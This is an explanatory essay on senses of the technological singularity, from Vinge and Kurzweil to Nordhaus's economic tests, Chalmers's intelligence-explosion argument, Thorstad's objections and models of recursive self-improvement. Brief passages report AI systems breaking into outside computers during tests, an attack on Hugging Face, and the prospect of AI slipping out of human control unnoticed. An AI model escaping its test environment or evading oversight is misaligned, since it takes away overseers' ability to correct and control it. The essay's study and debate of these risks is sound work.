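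Vinge suggested two signs that the singularity was approaching. Machines would take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite, and radical ideas would become commonplace faster. He thought that new ideas had once taken decades to enter the culture and now took about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age.

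Vinge also said what would count against his prediction. If the singularity were not going to happen, he expected growth in hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. People would have very powerful machines that never "woke up". The levelling off didn't happen on that schedule. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reports that supercomputer speed grew by 82 per cent a year from 2007 to 2015. That removes one reason to doubt Vinge, but one would also expect fast hardware if he were wrong about superhuman minds.

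The wall also can't be completely opaque, and Vinge didn't treat it as if it were. He spent much of the essay on what the "Post-Human era" might be like, and he urged people to choose good starting conditions for it. If nothing beyond the wall were predictable, they would have no basis for choosing. In the chess example, too, someone who can't predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will beat them.

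The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the black hole to make a different point. He told Business Insider that people might not be able to say exactly when they had crossed into the singularity, as The Week reported. Someone who falls into a black hole will "glide over the hole's event horizon", the boundary from which nothing can return. They are then cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, but to them everything still seems the same. (This is true of a very large black hole. A small one would tear the traveller apart before the horizon.)

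Vinge's wall is a limit to what people can see from outside, whereas Bostrom's horizon is a point of no return for those who cross it. In Bostrom's version, the singularity happens at a definite moment, but nobody notices. For example, a company might release a system that people could never bring back under control, months before it did anything alarming. The fact that daily life still feels normal is therefore only weak evidence that we haven't crossed the horizon. Bostrom didn't claim that we have. He saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, and compared today's AI to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

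### Accelerating change and the merger with machines

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, Ray Kurzweil defined the singularity as "a future period" in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life.

Kurzweil derives it from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which Sandberg sets out. The methods that come out of one stage of progress help to produce the next, so progress is exponential. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, so the rate of growth also grows exponentially. When a method such as shrinking transistors reaches its limits, a new one replaces it. Kurzweil sees biological evolution as an earlier part of the same process.

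Computing is his best evidence. Nordhaus estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year from 1940 to 2012, as engineers moved from vacuum tubes to microchips. But this pattern comes from the history of one technology. Nothing guarantees that a new method will be ready whenever an old one reaches its limits, or that the pattern holds for technology in general.

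No point on an exponential curve marks where the singularity begins. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science, for *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, that from any point on such a curve the future looks impossibly steep and the past irrelevantly flat. People in 1926 could also have felt that they had reached a critical point, so the feeling is not evidence of having reached one. Seth thinks people will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight.

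Kurzweil's date of 2045 is easier to check because he ties it to the merger of human and machine intelligence. If the merger means direct links between brains and computers, researchers could count the people who have them and test whether the links improve their thinking. But Kurzweil, who now advises a company in that field, also uses the idea more loosely. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he described putting language and purpose into machines, which people have already done, as "a way of us expanding who we are". If that counts, the merger began long ago and 2045 falls partway through it.

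The philosopher Susan Schneider objects that a person who undergoes radical enhancement might end their own life, "unbeknownst to them", and be replaced by someone else. On her view, the merger could go wrong in this way without anyone finding out, because whoever emerged would remember being the original person and would report that all was well.

### An economic singularity

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for the singularity in economic statistics. He first described it as the point at which superintelligent computers make people "economically superfluous", but for his calculations he defined it as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, fast enough for an economy to double in under four years.

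Cheap computing brings this about only if computing can readily replace other things. As Nordhaus puts it, "Consumers may love their iPhones, but they cannot eat the electronic output." Economists measure how readily one thing can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. Suppose computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to labour. If firms increase their use of computing relative to labour by more than 1 per cent, the elasticity is above one, and computing takes a growing share of their spending. If they increase it by less, computing's share shrinks, and even extremely rapid progress in computers eventually makes no difference to growth.

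When the elasticity is above one, the economy gradually turns into computers producing more computers, and growth keeps speeding up. Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant labour force, technology that made capital 10 per cent more productive every year, and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. Workers received a share of total income that shrank towards zero, but they were hardly "superfluous" in the everyday sense, since their wages were rising by 200 per cent a year by year 80.

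As capital replaces labour in Nordhaus's model, the growth rate rises exponentially, which is the pattern Kurzweil describes for technology. Neither curve has a mathematical singularity, meaning a date at which it becomes infinite, so both men have to choose a threshold. Nordhaus chose a growth rate of 20 per cent.

He then worked out what the statistics should show if an economy were on this path, and compared that with American data up to about 2014.

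| Expected sign | American record | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods whose prices fall fastest | Share fell slightly | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | About 1.3% a year since 1949, drifting down | No |
| Capital takes a growing share of national income | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods become cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | Fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% | No |
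| The capital stock grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output | No |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Growing, mainly through software and research | Yes |
| Wages grow faster | Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | No |

The two positive signs suggested that the singularity was still far off. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital receives about 80 per cent of national income. At the pace since 2000, capital's share in the United States would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would need more than a century to become dominant.

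Some technologists replied that the statistics miss most of what computers do for people, because many digital services are free. Nordhaus valued the time Americans spend online for personal purposes at about $135 billion a year, or 0.7 per cent of the economy. Counting it would have added 0.04 percentage points to annual productivity growth since 1995. The two signs he found also don't depend on measuring prices correctly.

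*Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, praises the tests as a good standard for later work. It says the best estimates put the elasticity between labour and capital below one, in which case the model produces no acceleration, but notes that many other economic models of a singularity are possible. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, one participant accepted the results as evidence against a singularity soon, but complained that Nordhaus had used a small amount of short-term data and strong assumptions about how technology would change.

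That complaint matters more now than it did then. The study was published in a journal as Nordhaus (2021), but the tests in the 2015 version use data from before the current generation of AI. They also assume that the elasticity stays the same. An AI that could replace an office worker would raise it, perhaps abruptly, and the rise would not have shown up in earlier trends in capital's share. The tests are therefore better at detecting an economic singularity that has begun than at ruling out a future one.

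Growth above 20 per cent is the clearest of the five definitions, though. Anyone could check it in the national accounts after a few months' delay, and no large economy is close to that rate.

### How the senses conflict

Yudkowsky sorted singularity arguments into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon (Vinge's limit to prediction) and the intelligence explosion. He gave each a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims support one another. The first is that technology helps produce better technology, so change speeds up. The second is that technology will before long improve on human intelligence, which will make the future very strange. The third is that improved minds will be able to improve themselves further.

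The strong claims of the three schools tend to contradict one another, and Yudkowsky complained that people mash the schools into "Singularity paste". Kurzweil's school holds that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can say fairly precisely when a given invention will arrive. A forecaster might extend Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to describe the computers of 2099. If smarter-than-human minds appear before then, the forecaster is predicting what those minds will build, which the event horizon school says is impossible. The forecast also conflicts with an intelligence explosion, because minds that think at the speed of transistors would improve computers faster than Moore's law predicts.

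Kurzweil expects human-level AI around 2029 and the merger around 2045, with sixteen years of forecastable progress in between. Vinge thought superhuman minds would follow human-level ones shortly, and his only guide to what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after that was an analogy to the rise of humankind. If the years from 2029 to 2045 go as Kurzweil expects, they will confirm his prediction of the singularity as he defines it and refute the predictions Vinge and Good made under their own definitions.

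Sandberg's longer list includes meanings that differ even more. One is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where progress stops accelerating and starts to slow down. Yudkowsky dismissed this as a definition without an argument, since nothing interesting follows from it. Another meaning is a crisis that occurs when society becomes so complex and interconnected that it is unstable. Sandberg also distinguishes a local singularity, in which one system or small group races ahead, from a global one that involves the whole economy.

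He also includes infinite progress in a finite time, but says that few people, if any, find it plausible. Critics who dismiss every singularity as physically impossible are usually attacking this version. Sandberg defends models that contain such infinities because they can describe growth well for a while and show that something has to change. World population, for example, long followed a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, but left it in the 1970s. The singularity was a property of the model, while actual population growth slowed.

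### The claims of 2026

When Altman announced the singularity in July, Gary Marcus objected that neither Altman nor anyone else making the claim had defined it. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus added that, as far as he knew, nobody else had asked for a definition. News coverage supports his objection, because journalists had to supply their own definitions. Live Science defined the singularity as a threshold beyond which people can't predict how AI will advance. The Week described it as a point at which people can't keep up with AI improving itself, and IBTimes UK, in *What Is the Singularity*, also required AI to have surpassed human intelligence.

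Marcus considered several senses of "the singularity" and concluded that none had been met. People haven't merged with machines, and he thinks they can still see some way into the future. Good's sense requires AI to go far beyond the best human experts, and Marcus called the idea that it had done so laughable. His bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten expert feats, including writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a Nobel-quality discovery, and by his count AI could manage two at most. He made that count four months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it may be out of date. His conclusion about Good's sense still holds, because that sense requires a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, and AI fails half of a laboratory's two-to-four-hour research tasks.

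Marcus is less convincing about control. He argued that people still control the technology because they can switch AI off, and that the attack on Hugging Face began when a person at OpenAI launched a test without the usual safeguards. Both points are fair, but he also says that greed is the main reason nobody switches it off. Being able to switch AI off is only somewhat reassuring if nobody is willing to do it, and on Bostrom's account people might lose that ability without noticing.

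In 2026, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment," according to IBTimes UK. The year before, he had argued in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that the change would feel gradual, and had predicted that AI would exceed human intelligence across the board by 2030. By that forecast, a singularity in Good's or Vinge's sense could still have been up to four years away when he announced it. His claim makes more sense if he meant the start of a period of rapid change, like Kurzweil's. But he would then need to explain what distinguishes 2026 from 2016, and he hasn't named a threshold.

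Live Science reported that Musk, without defining the singularity, cited as evidence AI systems that had broken into outside computers and solved open mathematical problems. These abilities are striking, but people can be surprised by them and still be able to predict some of what follows. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed the break-ins on badly isolated test environments. He agreed that AI was slowly beginning to do much of the work of improving AI, but said that people have used tools to make better tools since they first worked flint. He overlooks what Good considered new, which is a tool that could take over the designing. *Is This the Singularity?*, a newsletter essay, cites Anthropic's report that its models wrote 80 per cent of the company's new code in May. People still decide what to build, so these models are some way short of the machine Good described.

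Hassabis defined the singularity as "the era that we're in", which fits badly with his remark about foothills, since foothills come before the mountain. His definition also gives no criterion for when that era began, so no observation could prove him wrong. Marcus considered the foothills remark the safer claim, and it does at least imply that something larger lies ahead. In October Hassabis still expected AGI to take two or three years. In his usage, the singularity has started before AGI exists, whereas Good's intelligence explosion can't start until someone builds a machine far beyond AGI.

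## Whether AGI leads to a singularity, and in what order

Good's argument starts from a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything, and leaves out how people would get from AGI to that machine. The philosopher David Chalmers filled the gap in an article first published in 2010, in which "singularity" means an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence. He distinguishes three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is about as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

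1. People will build AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after (the amplification premise).

Chalmers concludes that superintelligence is coming, but he attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades.

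A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. It could be a disaster such as a nuclear war, a lack of desire to continue, or deliberate prevention. An upper limit on intelligence isn't a defeater, and neither is a pattern in which each improvement makes the next one smaller. If either exists, Chalmers's argument is wrong. (Chalmers admits that shortages of energy or money are a borderline case.) The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the think tank IEET after hearing Chalmers give the argument as a talk, took defeaters to be anything that might get in the way. This broader reading, which Chalmers's article rules out, would make the argument almost empty, since anything will happen unless something stops it. Prinz (2013) worries most that human life may end long before any singularity. That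 would be a disaster in Chalmers's sense, so Chalmers can accept the possibility and keep his argument.

### From human-level AI to something better

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it much faster. Developers have since made the most progress with machine learning, which he mentioned as another possible route. He said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Sixteen years later, the best models come close to a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and few critics now focus on this premise.

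The extension premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and get more intelligent systems by doing so. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make them more intelligent. Brain emulation may not be extendible either. A more accurate simulation of a brain is only a better copy, although people could run it faster or run many at once. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

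One could reject the extension premise by arguing that human intelligence is already at or near the maximum. Chalmers replies that it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the ceiling. A more serious worry is that language models learn first from what people have written, and a system that learns by imitating people might get stuck at about their level. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude shows that AI can get past that level in at least one field, since nobody had managed to prove it without AI. But developers have no equivalent of a proof checker for a legal strategy or a novel, so AI may pass the best humans early in some fields and late in others. Legg's forecast of three to six years between Minimal AGI and Full AGI is roughly a forecast of how long this stage will take.

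People have to do much of the work at this stage. An AI with the abilities of an average human couldn't design its successor, because the average human couldn't either. Machines take over the work only in the amplification premise.

### Whether each improvement leads to the next

Chalmers defends the amplification premise by induction. The first AI+ is better at designing AI than the people who designed it, so it can create a system more intelligent than any they could have created. That system can design a more intelligent one in the same way, and so on. The argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

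If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its creator, then after 49 generations the latest is over 100 times as intelligent as the original. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, each system is still more intelligent than the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow.

It is unclear what "100 times as intelligent" means. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recounts the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that growth can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. Chalmers accepts this and restricts the argument to scales that agree with people's ordinary judgements of intelligence. He also offers a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires one ability, such as programming, that helps a system create successors with more of the same ability. It also requires that other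 abilities people care about increase with that one. This second requirement is a substantial assumption, and Chalmers thinks it more plausible for scientific ability than for the capacity to be happy.

His evidence for the proportionality thesis is thin. He notes that Alan Turing was only relatively slightly better at design than an average human, yet Turing designed a computer while an average human would have designed nothing important.

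### Thorstad's objections and the replies

The fullest reply to Chalmers is Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence and disputes only the claim that its intelligence will then keep growing at an accelerating rate. He points out that Turing worked at the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so his example is weak evidence about the fortieth round of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. If so, intelligence and design ability aren't the same thing.

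Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easiest ones first, much as they catch the easiest fish in a pond first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, he argues, because the problems are hard no matter who works on them.

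Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) accepts that ideas get harder to find, but argues that growing research effort can offset this. Chips kept improving through that eighteen-fold decline because companies put far more money and people into research. Thorstad calls this growth unsustainable, and for human researchers he is probably right. But when AI does the research, better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, or better ones. Progress speeds up if research effort grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. The returns parameter compares the two, and Forethought's estimate favours acceleration.

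That reply assumes that twice as many AI researchers do about twice as much research. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, makes the same assumption. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper online, a critic objected that running two copies of one AI isn't like hiring two researchers, who each bring their own ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini answered that a company that has already hired the best engineers has to take on weaker ones, while every further copy of a talented engineer is as good as the first. The critic then accepted that a couple of copies would add about as much as Kirk-Giannini expected, but thought that if copies made up the entire staff, they would share the same blind spots and the company would become a "groupthink factory". Forethought expects far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones today, and the critic's worry is much harder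 to dismiss at that scale.

Thorstad's next objection concerns bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. The most likely bottleneck in AI research is the computing power needed for experiments. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), self-improvement will fizzle out if extra thinking can't make up for a shortage of experiments. Forethought replies that more efficient algorithms would let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. This helps only as long as useful experiments don't keep getting bigger.

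A severe bottleneck can still allow a great deal of change. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into one year. A tenfold limit on the speedup would rule out an explosion that continues indefinitely, but governments would still have very little time to respond.

Thorstad adds that growth eventually runs into physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the heat that circuits give off. Chalmers agrees there are limits, but sees little reason to think human brains are anywhere near them. Such limits are weak evidence that an explosion won't begin, though they may determine where it would end.

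Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting. Walsh's problem of scale applies here too. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a better measure that grows exponentially, and METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete are now an obvious candidate. Clark's *Automating AI Research* lists a more than thousandfold rise, from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. But few people would say that AI became a thousand times more intelligent in that time. METR's estimates therefore meet Thorstad's challenge but also support his suspicion that such numbers don't measure what the singularity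 argument requires.

He thinks that claims about sustained accelerating growth require extraordinary evidence, because such growth often stops. In a famous model published in 1960, the world's population becomes infinite in 2026.

Some of Thorstad's critics have responded by defending a weaker claim. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson separate a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety. A sceptic could fairly call this a retreat, since a burst of rapid progress that then fades isn't what Good described. But Thorstad's article is less effective against the weaker claim. He makes a good case that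 nobody has shown the proportionality thesis to hold over dozens of generations, but he doesn't show that AI research would fail to speed up tenfold.

### How soon is "soon after"?

The "soon after" in the extension premise follows from the definition of an extendible method as one that people can *easily* improve. Any such method will lead to rapid progress, but the definition doesn't settle whether machine learning will stay easy to improve once it reaches the human level.

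The induction in the amplification premise gives the order of events without dates. Chalmers acknowledges this and adds the assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than human brains. But faster hardware speeds up only the thinking. Forethought lists training time as one of the two main obstacles to a software explosion, because each new generation of AI could take months to train. It suggests that better algorithms would gradually shorten training too.

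The total time depends heavily on how long each generation takes. The 49 generations in the earlier example would take 49 years at one a year, about 12 years at one every three months, and less than a year at one a week. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time per generation the "generation time" and argues that earlier models have neglected it.

Chalmers's standard of "within decades" is also very relaxed. Thorstad says that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which he considers too slow for an intelligence explosion but which would be fast enough for Chalmers. Thorstad's objection about growth rates applies much more to Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes a model in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen months and becomes infinite at eighteen months.

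That result requires that improving an AI become *easier* as the AI becomes more intelligent. Bostrom inferred this from the history of computing, supposing that AI systems had doubled in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. As Thorstad notes, the effort was nowhere near constant. If the gains don't fade, "soon after" is a reasonable guess when it means within decades, but neither philosopher provides the evidence needed to support a claim of months.

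### AGI first, both together, or AGI alone

Kurzweil's dates of 2029 and 2045 leave sixteen years between AGI and the singularity. A gap that long requires something after AGI to be slow. The first AGI might be competent at office work but mediocre at AI research, or it might do good research while each new generation still takes a year or more to train. The singularity might also require more than software. According to EBSCO's *Technological singularity*, Kurzweil's version includes brain implants that increase human intellect, and implants need surgeons, medical trials and willing patients. Chalmers's argument is compatible with this order, since he allows decades for each step.

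Vinge and the young Yudkowsky expected AGI and the singularity to arrive almost together. Chalmers quotes a calculation that Yudkowsky published in 1996. Computing speed was doubling about every two years, and Yudkowsky assumed that it would keep doubling with every two years of work as the researchers experience time. Once AIs do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, which fits infinitely many doublings into four years. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument. Its weak point is that building a chip factory doesn't take less time just because the chip designers think faster.

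In Forethought's scenario, only the software improves, running on existing chips, so no new factories are needed. Dramatically more advanced AI could follow within months of the first system that can do all of AI research. AGI and superintelligence would arrive together in this way only if the first AGI is already an excellent AI researcher, the gains hold up over many short generations, and nobody stops the process.

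The milestones can also coincide because of how people define them. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses "weak singularity" for the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, which is almost the same event as reaching AGI in a demanding sense, such as Hassabis's. Definitions can also change the order, because AI's abilities are so uneven. If AGI must cover every cognitive task, it arrives only when the AI's worst ability reaches the human level, and by then its best abilities may be far beyond that. If AI research is one of the best, an intelligence explosion could be well under way before the system counts as AGI. People who use different definitions might therefore disagree about which milestone came first, even if they agree about what the machines can do.

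AGI might also arrive without a singularity following it. Thorstad thinks the evidence supports this outcome if AI does reach the human level. Huang also accepts AGI without a singularity, but he dismisses the singularity without offering a comparable argument. This position is hard to confirm, because for many years nobody could tell whether an intelligence explosion was late or would never happen.

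Thorstad argues that the gains will fade. Chalmers thinks it more likely that someone will choose to stop. People might prevent the research by law or force, and an AI+ might decline to build a successor, either because people designed it that way or because a more capable rival wouldn't be in its interest.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, cautions that if a method for keeping AI aligned with human intentions is 99.9 per cent accurate in each generation, its accuracy falls to about 95 per cent after 50 generations and 61 per cent after 500. OpenAI has said that it would stop short of superintelligence if building it meant losing human control.

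Not everyone would necessarily stop. When Chalmers discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the American government wouldn't attempt it, for fear that a foreign power would develop the technology first. He also notes that a single AI+ that greatly values building better successors might be enough to set off the explosion, if no other AI+ already existed to restrain it.

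### AI that automates only AI research

In all three of those orders, AGI comes before the singularity or at the same time. But an AI that did AI research and little else could lead to a singularity before AGI. Forethought describes systems that could replace any remote researcher or engineer at a leading AI company and carry out the whole of AI development, from choosing research questions and designing experiments to training the next model. These systems might not qualify as AGI, because they could do all of this without being able to practise law, teach children or understand a joke.

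Chalmers wrote in 2010 that an AI well below the human level overall could start the chain, as long as it could create something significantly more intelligent than itself. He knew of no clear example and doubted that one would be easy to find.

In 2026 Clark estimated a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor, with no human involvement, by the end of 2028. He doesn't believe AI can yet come up with radical new ideas, but he doubts that it needs to. He thinks most progress in AI comes from making a system bigger, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. An AI without original ideas could keep making progress this way, though more slowly than one with them. He is less sure that AI can automate research than engineering, and he admits that the insights that occasionally transform the field may be a different kind of work.

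If he is right and the chain starts, the outcome depends on how closely AI research is linked to other abilities. If the links are strong, each generation also gets better at law, medicine and everything else, and AGI would be a product of the explosion. Chalmers notes that the links needn't be direct, because a system that is bad at medicine might be very good at designing a system that is good at it. If the links are weak, the result might be a machine that is superhuman at designing AI but still poor at much of what people do. It wouldn't be superintelligence, which can't be confined to one field.

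A pure software route can therefore begin an intelligence explosion before AGI, but can't complete one without reaching AGI or something beyond it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process, and the singularity as the state in which the process ends. Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion can both precede AGI, but the singularity can't, at least if it consists of artificial superintelligence.

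One objection is that AI research isn't narrow enough to be automated without AGI. Someone who runs a research programme has to choose between projects, notice when a result is too good to be true, and judge what users will want from the next model. An AI that could replace everyone at an AI company might already be AGI by many definitions. I. J. Good's critics could make the same objection about machine design in general. The objection has some force against Forethought's fully automated laboratory, but less against a partly automated one. Ord counts self-improvement as recursive even while people do almost all the work, and an AI with serious gaps in its abilities could still speed up research if people did the work it couldn't.

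The length of the gap depends on what AGI requires. Abilities that a computer can practise and check by itself might follow within months. Others need evidence from outside the computer, such as how patients respond to treatment. If the definition of AGI includes physical work, AGI might not be reached until somebody has built and tested the robots.

### Enhanced and networked people

Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence could also come from enhanced or networked people. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, suggests that anyone who talks about the singularity should say whether they mean AI or "IA", the amplification of human intelligence. He defines a singularity as the combination of acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This definition doesn't require the superintelligence to be a machine, so a singularity could happen without AGI.

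Enhancement would cause an explosion only if enhanced people were better at finding further enhancements and those enhancements arrived quickly. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, expects people to reach superintelligence by rewriting their own biological "source code". Genetic changes made before birth would be very slow. If each generation were 10 per cent more intelligent than the last and took 25 years to grow up and make its own discoveries, the 49 generations in the earlier example would take more than 1,200 years. Drugs and implants for adults could work faster, but each round would need testing on people.

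Chalmers suspects that the brain would hold the process back, because neurons are slow and the brain's structure may limit what it can learn to do. He therefore expects biological enhancement to be at most the first stage of an explosion that later moves to machines. He also counts people with implants as artificial in his argument, so an intelligent enough person with an implant would be AI+. AI+ could then exist before anyone had built a human-level machine.

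Networks of people and computers are the most familiar form of Vinge's idea, and the hardest to classify. A laboratory whose scientists use AI all day can do things that none of them could do alone, and some of its work is building better AI. But organisations have outperformed individuals for thousands of years without anyone calling them superintelligent. If the AI does more and more of the work, this route also gradually becomes automated AI research.

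Nobody has yet used drugs, genes or implants to raise adult intelligence far beyond the natural range, while AI has advanced greatly since Vinge wrote. A singularity through biology alone is still possible in principle, which matters mainly because it shows that a singularity does not require AGI by definition.

### What decides whether the milestones are separate in time

AGI is a level of ability, whereas an intelligence explosion is a process of improvement. A machine can reach AGI without improving further, and an intelligence explosion can begin in a machine that hasn't reached AGI. Their order depends on whether AI learns to do AI research before, or along with, everything else people can do. It also depends on whether the gains fade from one generation to the next and, if they don't, how long each generation takes. The table shows what would follow in each case, assuming no defeater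 intervenes.

| | AI research automated well before other abilities | AI research automated along with other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Gains fade** | AGI comes later, if at all, with no singularity | AGI with no singularity |
| **Gains hold up, slow generations** | Explosion begins first, and AGI may follow years later | AGI first, singularity years later |
| **Gains hold up, fast generations** | Explosion begins first, and AGI may follow within months | Practically together |

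Which column a forecaster chooses depends partly on how they define AGI. Someone who expects AGI only when machines can do every task, including physical ones, probably belongs in the left-hand column, because laboratories have strong reasons to automate their own research before physical work such as plumbing. Someone who would call a competent office worker AGI might even see it arrive before AI can do research unaided, which would add a further delay between AGI and any explosion.

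The choice between the rows doesn't depend on definitions. Even if an AI could do every job in a laboratory, each improvement after the first few generations might take more work than the last one saved.

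## When self-improvement accelerates: the mathematics

Whether the gains fade depends on how strongly an AI's present ability affects the speed at which it improves. Modellers usually describe this with one equation, in which A stands for the AI's capability and t for time:

dA/dt = k × A^p

The left side is the rate at which capability rises. On the right, k sets the overall pace and the exponent p sets the strength of the feedback. When capability doubles, the rate of improvement goes up by a factor of 2^p, which is 1.4 for p = 0.5, 2 for p = 1 and 2.3 for p = 1.2. Each doubling has to add twice as much capability as the last, so it takes longer than the last if p is below 1, the same time if p equals 1, and less time if p is above 1.

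To find capability at any date, divide both sides by A^p and integrate, which means adding up all the small changes since the start. If capability starts at 1, the result for every p other than 1 is:

A = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))

For p = 1 it is the ordinary exponential, A = e^(kt). The table takes k to be 1 per year.

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
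| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 9 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 12 | 148 | no finite value |

With p = 0.5, capability grows roughly with the square of time, and each doubling takes 41 per cent longer than the one before. With p = 1, every doubling takes just over eight months. With p = 1.2, the first doubling takes nearly eight months, and each later one takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. The formula for capability is then 1/(1 − 0.2t)^5. The bracket reaches zero at year five, so the curve has a mathematical singularity there. For any p above 1, the singularity occurs at t = 1/((p − 1)k).

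It is very hard to tell from data whether p is slightly below or slightly above 1. After five years, capability would be about 132 for p = 0.99, 148 for p = 1 and 169 for p = 1.01. Of these three curves, only the one for p = 1.01 reaches infinity, after a hundred years.

Like Sandberg, Ord treats such an infinity as a sign that the model will stop fitting at some point, not as a forecast.

### Where the exponent comes from

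Several recent models get their exponent from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, long before anyone applied it to AI research. In his equation, A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in each other's way. With λ = 0.6, twice as many people make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. β, which is above 0, allows for ideas becoming harder to find. A larger β makes the growth rate fall faster as technology advances. If the number of researchers stays fixed, technology can't sustain even exponential growth, because the exponent on A, 1 − β, is below 1. Jones's explanation for past exponential growth was that the population had been growing exponentially too.

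Once AI does the research, the workforce no longer depends on the human population. Let C be the computing power available and let A now measure how efficiently AI software uses it. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δC^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power stays fixed, δC^λ is a constant, and the equation has the same form as the first one, with p = 1 + λ − β. Better software enlarges the workforce, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also means the easier ideas have already been found, which subtracts β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, that is, if λ/β is above 1.

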